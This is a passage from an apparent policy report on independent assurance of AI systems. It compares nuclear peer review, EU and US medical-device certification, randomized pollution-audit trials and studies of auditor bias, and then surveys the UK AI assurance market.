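Much of the evidence needed to assure AI in nuclear facilities is still missing. Researchers have no agreed list of AI component failures to guide hazard analysis. They also know too little about how well operators can spot errors that look plausible, how long training data stay representative, and how much testing to repeat after an update. In weld inspection, a shortage of defective welds limits both training and testing. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase of the necessary research, and estimated three to ten years for the phase that includes AI in control rooms.

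### Whether AI developers share these conditions

INPO works with a small group of companies that run similar nuclear plants. It has 22 members, down from the 27 given in an earlier INPO text in NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The most capable AI models also come from a small number of companies, which understand one another's technology. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic took a small step towards peer review by running some of their safety tests on each other's models. But thousands of other organisations build products on these models, and a peer-review group of leading developers would not see how a hospital or a power plant uses those products.

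Liability is a larger difference. No pool makes one AI developer pay for another's accident, and no mutual insurer gives developers a financial reason to inspect their rivals. Developers do share some reputational risk, since a disaster at one company could lead to strict rules for all. Three Mile Island suggests that this risk can be a strong motive, but nuclear operators acted on it only after the accident. Lawmakers could create a liability pool for AI before an accident, though they would have to decide who belongs in it and which losses it covers.

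In most places, no regulator can license AI developers' products and stop their operations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can with nuclear plants. Managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) until the NRC closed the plant. A voluntary AI review body could face the same resistance with no regulator to step in.

Competition may be the hardest condition to change. US electricity companies have often served separate regions, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes, and they still share safety information where they now compete. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The nuclear industry is beginning to face this problem too. According to Gallier, INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that it can talk to new reactor companies about designs they want to protect,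 and it has had little contact with some makers of very small reactors. If INPO can persuade these rivals to share their failures, AI developers will have a closer model than the utilities.

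## The medical-device record of private certifiers

In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies decide whether makers may sell most medium- and high-risk medical devices. Notified bodies compete for the makers' business. In the United States, a public regulator, the FDA, decides, and private reviewers have only a small role.

### From risk class to certificate

Suppose the maker of the X-ray model wants to sell it to European hospitals. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), it would go through these steps:

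1. The maker works out the device's risk class, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Makers of most class I devices can declare compliance themselves. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, and its class rises with the harm a wrong answer could do. A model that could delay treatment of a collapsed lung would probably be IIb or III.
2. The maker chooses a notified body that an EU state has designated for that type of device. It cannot apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals.
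3. The maker signs a contract and agrees to pay the body's fee, which usually depends on the hours or days of work.
4. Assessors audit the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, producing and monitoring its products. They also review the technical file, which contains the design, risk analysis and clinical evidence. They read the file for every class III device, but generally only a sample of files for a maker's medium-risk devices.
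5. If the assessors are satisfied, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years.
6. The body audits the maker at least once a year after that, and at least once every five years it must arrive unannounced.

A national authority supervises each notified body. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help the authority assess new applicants, but they have no direct role in supervision afterwards. Supervision can therefore be stricter in some countries than in others.

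The maker chooses and pays the notified body that assesses its product. EU law and technical standards set the criteria, but the notified body has to interpret them for each product. The maker receives the full report and authorities can ask for it, while the public sees at most a summary. The notified body grants or refuses the certificate, and a national authority can order a dangerous product off the market.

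Notified bodies rarely refuse an application. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all of them and found that, by the end of February 2026, they had received 31,902 applications under the device regulation and refused 989, or about 3%. The most common reasons were that the product was outside the body's permitted scope or that the application was incomplete. The low refusal rate doesn't prove leniency, because assessors usually ask a maker to fix a problem and a maker can withdraw an application that is going badly. But refusal rates are little use for telling a strict body from a lax one.

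### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one in its approved design. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, about 300,000 women received implants with the cheaper gel, and about a quarter of the implants later removed had ruptured. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2013.

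PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP employees removed the evidence of the cheaper gel before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not inspect the implants themselves or PIP's business records. Inspectors from the French regulator found the unapproved gel in 2010.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have done more. At a trial in 2013, lawyers for victims and distributors complained that it had never checked an implant, although it could have taken samples or visited unannounced. Its lawyers replied that checking implants was never its job (Medical Xpress, 2013). The court ordered TÜV Rheinland and its French affiliate to make initial compensation payments (CMS, *French PIP/TÜV decision*). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this, finding that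 they had no obligation to sample or test implants on the market (FDAnews, *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*).

German courts had also rejected a patient's claim, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). But they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Taylor Wessing (2017) pointed out that the ruling left liability to national courts, which apply different rules.

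France's supreme court overturned the Aix decision in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains that a notified body faced with signs of non-compliance should inspect the devices, check the maker's raw-material purchases and visit unannounced. Lower courts still disagreed about whether there had been such signs. In January 2021 an appeal court in Versailles found that TÜV Rheinland had not known of any and had not breached its duties, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*. Four months later, the Paris court held it negligent for part of the period.

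TÜV Rheinland maintains that it could not have discovered the fraud, and its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* stresses that the criminal courts treated the company as one of PIP's victims. Both points deserve some weight, since PIP went to great lengths to deceive the inspectors. However, a duty that begins only when the certifier sees a warning sign gives little protection against a manufacturer that hides such signs. Comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made might have exposed the fraud cheaply.

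An AI developer could similarly submit one version of a model for assessment and give customers another. An assessor should therefore check that the version in use is the one it tested, preferably by taking a copy from a customer's system without warning.

### Reporters with fake implants

Journalists have tested whether notified bodies would approve a plainly unsafe product. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented metal hip with the same design faults as one already withdrawn from sale. A notified body in central Europe was prepared to approve it. Jet Schouten, a Dutch journalist, later presented netting from a bag of mandarins as a mesh implant and received encouraging replies.

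Neither product reached patients. The reporters in the hip test succeeded by looking for a lenient body. This suggests that an unscrupulous maker could have done the same, but it does not show how many bodies would have agreed. Both tests took place under the older, weaker law, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the bodies now operating.

### What the 2017 regulation changed

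The PIP case strongly influenced the 2017 regulation, which made unannounced audits compulsory and required states to assess notified bodies more thoroughly and manufacturers to supply more clinical evidence. Expert panels now give a second opinion on some of the riskiest devices, though they had issued only 31 opinions by late 2025.

Every notified body had to apply for designation again. The process has taken an average of 1,041 days, or almost three years, although the most recent successful applicant needed 745 days. For the first few years there were too few designated bodies to handle both new products and the thousands of older ones that needed new certificates. Lawmakers extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 for high-risk products and the end of 2028 for medium-risk ones. Some products that the stricter rules were meant to cover could therefore stay on sale for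 years with certificates issued under the old law.

Capacity has since recovered. The Austrian institute counted 52 notified bodies for medical devices in February 2026. They had issued 18,010 certificates, up from 224 five years earlier. But certification is still slow. Of the bodies that had certified both a product and its maker's quality system, 51% said this typically took 13 to 18 months after the contract was signed, and another 31% said 19 to 24 months.

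Makers cause part of the delay. In the same survey, 38 of the 52 bodies said at most half of the submissions they received were complete. The bodies have an interest in blaming their customers, but an earlier survey also found that the time was split almost evenly between makers and bodies.

All notified bodies publish their fees, but the fees are hard to compare because most bodies don't use the standard template designed by EU authorities. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) concludes that compliance costs are disproportionate and fall most heavily on small companies and makers of niche devices. It also states that limited data prevented a full comparison of costs and benefits.

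Some makers have responded by withdrawing products. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. This figure does not measure how many useful devices patients have lost, because a company might drop a duplicate product, an unsafe one, or the only device suitable for a small group of children. The EU has no complete register of devices on sale, so nobody can count the losses reliably.

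The safety benefits are also hard to measure. No scandal on the scale of PIP has emerged since the regulation took effect, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because PIP's fraud went undiscovered for years. In one survey, 71% of notified bodies and consultants, who earn money from certification, thought trust in the system had increased, compared with 46% of manufacturers, who pay for it, and their trade associations.

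### The reform proposed in December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices, after its evaluation found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The proposal would set time limits for assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). It would also relax the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). A separate draft would standardise notified bodies' timelines and make their quotations and costs clearer (Reed Smith, *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*).

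The German testing industry's trade association objects that the Commission's plan would largely abolish unannounced audits (TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*). Its members sell audits and would lose business, but the objection is serious. Ending five-year renewals could save a lot of repeated paperwork at little risk if annual surveillance stays strict. Cutting unannounced audits as well would weaken a check that might have caught PIP.

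Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). National health ministers agreed their position on 8 December (Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). Parliament and the ministers still have to agree on a final text. TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of the ministers' position but warned of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It would prefer to limit lighter and cheaper checks to makers with a proven record, which seems a better way to save effort than reducing checks for everyone.

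### Outside reviewers in the United States

Since the late 1990s, the FDA has let accredited outside firms review some devices submitted through its 510(k) route, which is for products similar to existing ones. The FDA publishes a list of eligible device types, which excludes the highest-risk class and, generally, permanent implants and devices that sustain life.

As in Europe, the maker chooses and pays the firm. The firm reviews the submission against the FDA's criteria and sends the file to the agency with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. For an ordinary 510(k) submission, its target is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to reply. A maker that uses an outside firm does not pay the FDA's review fee, which was about $24,000 in the 2025 financial year for companies without a discount.

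Few makers use the programme, and outside firms have handled only a few percent of 510(k) submissions in recent years. One reason is probably that FDA staff often repeated the firm's review, so a maker could pay for a private review and still have to wait for the FDA's. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the FDA promised to train the firms better and stop routinely repeating their reviews. Its 2020 guidance set out what it expects from them.

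The FDA's performance reports on the programme mainly cover the number and timing of reviews, which are poor guides to whether outside reviewers catch dangerous products. Re-review by FDA staff could provide useful evidence, since each disagreement might reveal a weakness in the firm's work or the agency's. But their second opinion is not independent when they have already read the firm's recommendation.

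A related US scheme let accredited firms inspect factories. Congress's audit office reported in 2007 that these firms had completed only a handful of inspections. Manufacturers had little reason to volunteer for an extra inspection and risk bad findings, particularly if the result met only one country's requirements.

### One audit for several regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program makes outside inspection more attractive by letting one audit serve several countries. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the programme. Canada requires makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to take part. The FDA accepts the audits in place of its own routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem.

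The device maker chooses and pays an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. But the regulators set the methods for auditing, grading findings and calculating audit time. They also receive the reports and sometimes watch the auditors work. This oversight makes it harder for an auditor to win business by offering a quicker or more lenient audit.

The EU is only an observer, but 13 of its notified bodies also work as auditing organisations. They have issued more than 1,600 European certificates after combined audits, in which one visit can meet both sets of requirements.

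A mistake in a shared audit can mislead every country that relies on it. Like certificates for managing AI, the audits cover a company's procedures rather than the performance of its products, so the participating regulators still decide separately whether to allow each product.

### AI devices that change after approval

European and US regulators both treat medical AI as a medical device, with extra guidance for software. In the EU, most medical AI needs review by a notified body, and the AI Act adds further requirements. A Commission proposal would remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk category, according to Medical Device Network. In the US, an outside firm may review an AI device if the device type is on the eligible list.

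Frequent updates cause more difficulty. In Europe, a maker has to consult its notified body before significantly changing a certified device. Changes to existing certificates already account for 9,724 applications in the Austrian survey, about 30% of the total. If the maker of the X-ray model wanted to retrain it every three months, it could easily finish the next version before the notified body had approved the last one.

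The FDA's solution is a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the original device. Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve these plans in 2022. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of the changes.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from two further types of X-ray machine.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also states in advance what result each test must reach.
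- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The maker can then release an update that follows the plan without making a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A new use, such as detecting lung cancer, would need a new submission, as would a significant change outside the plan.

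| | Pre-approved change plan | European recertification |
|---|---|---|
| When does the assessor decide? | Before the new version exists | When the certificate is due for renewal, after up to five years |
| What does the assessor judge? | The planned changes and the maker's method for testing them | Whether the product and quality system still meet the law, including experience in use |
| Who approves an ordinary update? | The maker, if the update passes the agreed tests | The notified body, if the change is significant |

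The plan saves the regulator from reviewing every update, but it relies on the maker to run the tests honestly and on the tests being good. For example, the protocol might require the model to find at least 270 of 300 collapsed lungs in untreated patients. A version that found exactly 270 would have a true detection rate of roughly 86% to 93%, with 95% confidence. That result would be much better evidence than a pooled score that includes patients with chest drains.

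Repeated attempts can weaken even a well-designed test. Suppose that an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries ten such versions and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A maker that tests on the same 300 images each time could also unintentionally tune the model to them. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, record failures and require fresh test images. For higher-risk devices, an outside assessor could keep the images.

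Under a similar arrangement in the proposed EU reform, makers would agree their plans with notified bodies, an idea that Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* links to AI. A private body chosen by the maker would then approve the rules under which the maker approves its own updates. This could work well if the body has AI specialists and sees the test results afterwards. Otherwise, a weak plan could let through many poor updates before anyone outside the company noticed.

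### Capacity, cost and rigour

Europe made its private assessors stricter, and for several years it had too few of them. The shortage delayed new products and kept old certificates in force, which postponed some of the safety benefits. A government that plans to require independent assessment of AI should therefore ensure there are enough competent assessors before the requirement takes effect, or apply it first to the riskiest uses.

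The US programme had a different problem. The outside firms' reviews freed little of the FDA's time when the agency repeated their work. It can save more time by relying on the firms, but only if it has good evidence that they are competent. Checking a random sample thoroughly would take less time than repeating every review, and a firm would not know in advance which of its files the FDA would check.

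In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new devices that reached the European market between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27% of those approved first in the EU and 14% of those approved first in the US. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the devices. Even so, it is hard to tell from comparisons between Europe and the US whether public or private assessors are better.

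Europe's private certifiers may have contributed to this gap, but the legal standards also differed, with the FDA requiring evidence of effectiveness for many high-risk devices that European law did not. A public agency applying the weaker European standard might have approved the same products. Makers may also have launched their more experimental devices in Europe because approval was quicker there. That speed advantage has since shifted, and some companies now launch first in the US, so results from that period may not apply today.

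Waiting times are also hard to compare, because a European certificate can cover an audit of the maker's whole quality system as well as the product, whereas the FDA usually clears a 510(k) device without inspecting the factory first. A fairer test of private review would keep the rules and the products the same. The FDA could give a random sample of eligible submissions to both its own staff and an outside firm, keep each from seeing the other's findings, and publish how often they disagreed and which of the devices later caused harm.

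## Experiments on who chooses and pays the assessor

Researchers can test how much it matters who picks or pays the assessor by changing only that. The most informative experiment so far involved pollution auditors in India.

### The assessor's choice in numbers

A small model helps explain why an assessor might pass a product that ought to fail. A false pass pays when

d × V + s > q × L

V is the profit the assessor expects from the client's future business, and d is how much an honest fail lowers the chance of getting that business. The assessor also saves s by skipping tests whose result no longer matters. But there is a chance q that someone catches the false pass, and the assessor then loses L in profit by being barred from all future work.

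Suppose V is $20,000, d is 60%, s is $5,000, q is 2% and L is $100,000. The table shows how three reforms change the choice. Random assignment reduces d to zero, because the client no longer decides which assessor returns. Re-checks raise q to 10%. A higher fixed fee increases the profit on all work by half, which raises both V and L.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false pass | Expected penalty | What pays better |
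|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $17,000 | $2,000 | False pass |
| Random assignment only | $5,000 | $2,000 | False pass |
| Higher fixed fee only | $23,000 | $3,000 | False pass |
| Re-checks only | $17,000 | $10,000 | False pass |
| Assignment and re-checks | $5,000 | $10,000 | Honest report |
| All three | $5,000 | $15,000 | Honest report |

With these figures, no single reform is enough. A higher fee makes things worse if the client still chooses the assessor, because the assessor loses more if the client leaves. Combined with the other two reforms, a higher fee raises the amount a bribe must exceed from $5,000 to $10,000. The results depend on the figures used; for example, re-checks alone would be enough if they caught more than 17% of false passes.

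### The Gujarat trial

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

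Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two large cities, randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
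2. A central pool, which the researchers had funded, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

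Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the re-checks.

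Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits under the new rules, so the change cannot be explained by better auditors joining the scheme.

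Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because an honest report put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

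The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall in emissions to 0.11 standard deviations. The team had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including those plants' past violations.

The team introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some clues about accuracy pay and re-checks. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules but not at the others. Audit firms that had recently had a re-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they thought a re-check could happen there too. There is no separate estimate for random assignment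 or pooled fees, and Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak without the other reforms.

They tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, using an incomplete estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors. But they leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by the company behind a project. If that company can choose its auditor in practice, much of the benefit could disappear.

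### Car testers and factory auditors

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) looked for similar effects in existing records of 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price, but most also sell repairs and want drivers to return. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the following year.

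Each additional competing station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was stronger among stations in their first year, which had few established customers.

The researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, because stations in crowded areas might test better cars. They also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of nearby stations. Finally, they compared older and newer cars. The test is easier to cheat on cars built before the 2001 model year, because the rules let them pass with more of their self-checks incomplete. The link with competition appeared in those cars and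 almost disappeared in newer ones.

This is fairly persuasive evidence, but nobody assigned rivals to stations at random or measured the cars' real emissions. Pass rates at the organisations' own stations fell by about 0.8 points with each neighbour, so something else about crowded areas also seems to affect results. The study still suggests that competition for clients can make assessors more lenient, which is relevant to Europe's competing notified bodies.

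*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits, mostly for brands that bought from the factories. The average audit found 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories.

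| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations found |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | About 2% more |

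Whether the auditor had a graduate degree made no clear difference. Unannounced audits, of the kind that might have exposed the PIP fraud, found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the gap could be due to chance.

These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat, and their causes are less certain. The auditing company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, which makes bias in the choice of auditors less likely. But buyers usually decided who paid, and a factory may have been in better condition when it was paying. There were also no re-checks, so a longer list of violations might reflect stricter auditors as well as more accurate ones. The result for returning auditors supports rotating staff, but a new team has to spend time learning how the factory works.

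### When the assessor has to make a judgement

The model above leaves out unintentional bias. A pollution auditor who falsifies a reading knows the truth, but people who have to interpret evidence can lean towards a client without intending to. Courts are a useful comparison because opposing sides often hire their own experts. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that records of real cases can show that experts favour the side that hired them, but not whether lawyers picked experts who already agreed with them or the experts shifted their views after being hired.

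*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was more evident on the less standardised of the two scales.

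In a newer experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them, at random, that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side. A structured method for comparing explanations did not remove this bias. The participants were not real expert witnesses and had no future business at stake, so the experiment may understate the pressure on a working expert.

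Both experiments are relevant to AI assurance because assessors often have to weigh mixed evidence. An assessor hired by a developer could reach a defensible overall rating and still write a report that dwells on the reassuring tests.

### Whether the results apply to AI

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of who chooses or pays an assessor of AI systems, though there are many proposals for changing both. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to assessors whom the developer did not select. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to move away from direct financial dependence on the companies they audit before the sector grows much larger. These proposals are sensible,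 but the evidence for them comes from other fields.

One obstacle is that many AI safety judgements are harder to check than pollution, which is easy to measure again. A second laboratory can rerun a weld-inspection model on the same scans and compare its count of missed cracks with the first laboratory's. It is much harder to re-check a conclusion that a general-purpose model would not help someone build a weapon, because two honest experts could disagree and it might never become clear who was right.

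The expected penalty of $15,000 with all three reforms in place assumes that a re-check always exposes a false pass and never contradicts an honest report. If a second expert would instead reject 60% of false passes and 40% of honest reports, lying would add only 10% × (60% − 40%) = 2 percentage points to the chance of punishment, or $3,000 to the expected penalty. That is less than the $5,000 an assessor saves by skipping the work. Accuracy pay would also be risky, because it could reward assessors for guessing what the second expert will say.

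The reply is that random assignment and pooled fees don't depend on cheap measurement. In this example, with the higher fee, letting the client choose the assessor would add $18,000 to the temptation. Random assignment removes that sum even if nobody ever learns the right answer. To deal with the remaining $5,000, a public body could inspect test logs and repeat a few mechanical tests, which would show whether the assessor had done the work without settling the final judgement. This reply seems right, but the Gujarat trial did not test random assignment and pooled fees without re-checks.

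The small number of qualified assessors is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. If only four organisations can assess a frontier model and one has a conflict of interest, each of the other three will assess the same developer about every third time. They will still have some reason to stay on good terms with it, particularly if it can restrict their access or hire their staff. A regulator would also hesitate to bar one of only three assessors, which weakens the penalty for a false pass. But an assessor with very few possible clients depends heavily on each one, so taking the choice of assessor away from developers may matter more in AI than it did in Gujarat.

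*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites the Gujarat trial on the danger of repeat business, but predicts that a market in which developers choose their auditors would build capacity faster and offer a wider range of skills. A central pool could lose that advantage if it set fees too low, though in Gujarat the fee was generous and more auditors volunteered than the trial needed. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client. A non-renewable term of several years might be a good compromise for a frontier developer. A proposed US clearinghouse would assign AI auditors, but it would still need rules on fees, access and later employment.

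Researchers could test part of this without waiting for a regulator. They could give people who assess AI systems the same system and evidence, with planted flaws, and tell each one, at random, that the developer, a buyer or a public body had hired them. By the usual rule of thumb, researchers would need about 22 assessors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 0.85 standard deviations between two groups. For a difference of 0.5, they would need about 64 per group, which may be more specialists in frontier models than they could recruit. Assessors of narrower systems, such as medical software, would be easier to find.

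## Surveys and pilots of AI assurance services

No trial like the one in Gujarat has tested the AI assurance services now on sale, so the evidence on them comes from surveys, interviews, small pilots and the first results from laws that require audits.

### The size of the UK market

The UK has some of the most detailed market figures. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,600 people and contributing about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly their sales minus the cost of the goods and services they bought in.

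| Type of supplier | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that use AI and assure it in-house | 33 |

The market for independent assessment is probably much smaller than the total. AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, and the specialised companies contribute only £360 million. Suppliers sell technical tools for assessing AI systems, but also consulting, advice and training that help clients set up their own processes. DSIT does not separate the income from the two.

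The UK government's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 but also mentions "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms", which it attributes to the same 2024 study. No combination of the study's four groups adds up to 161. The roadmap doesn't explain the smaller number, which may come from a narrower definition of an assurance firm. Until the department explains it, 524 is the safer figure to quote, as a count of everyone who supplies any AI assurance product.

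Forecasts of the market's size are even less certain, and they do not measure the quality of the work. In 2024 the department projected that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, which implies growth of about 18% a year. Ten months later the roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion, or about 30% a year, if barriers to adopting AI are removed.

### What buyers and sellers report

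In the department's online survey of 1,347 business leaders from seven industries, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with UK regulations. Almost all were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red-teaming.

The department also held focus groups with 35 members of the public. Participants said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer. They relied on shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks, so they could trust a mark even if the assessment behind it was poor.

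Sellers of assurance describe different problems. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, interviewed an undisclosed number of assurance providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Many said that clients sought assurance mainly to protect their reputations, although foreign laws were becoming a stronger reason. Providers often struggled to get access to systems, especially when the client had bought its AI from another company. Some dealt with this by placing staff in the client's team or by having the client write access rights into its contract with the developer.

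Many providers also propose fixes for the weaknesses they find, and the larger providers help address them. Clients presumably find this useful, but a firm that helps design a safeguard and later assesses it is checking its own work.

In *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research and advocacy groups. The interviewees agreed that assurance is meant to check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that assessors need technical, legal and risk-management skills, usually spread across a team. Beyond that, they disagreed so much that Groves and colleagues found "no coherent set of activities" that counts as AI assurance. Some wanted standards to make the work consistent, while others thought standards narrow it too much.

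The fifteen interviews show that two buyers who both order "AI assurance" might receive very different services, but they are too few to show how common each opinion is.

### Four barriers and three routes to quality

The roadmap identifies four barriers to a trustworthy market:

- **Quality.** Buyers cannot easily tell good services from bad ones. A review by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures.
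- **Skills.** Providers struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and small firms find it hardest.
- **Access to information.** Clients worry about revealing trade secrets, and some have not recorded the information an assessor needs.
- **Innovation.** Assessors need new methods as AI improves, but the market gives them little reason to invest in research.

The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular procedures such as a bias audit, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. A consortium will draft a code of ethics and a skills framework before anyone designs a certificate.

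Starting with people is practical because their skills may stay useful after a particular test goes out of date, and because certifying a procedure too early could give official approval to a method that experts still dispute. But clients can still put pressure on a qualified assessor. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, the number of recorded violations varied more with who paid than with whether the auditors had taken an extra training course, which is a reason not to expect too much from training alone. Some of the experts Groves and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about professional certification.

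### Pilots in Singapore and at Carnegie Mellon

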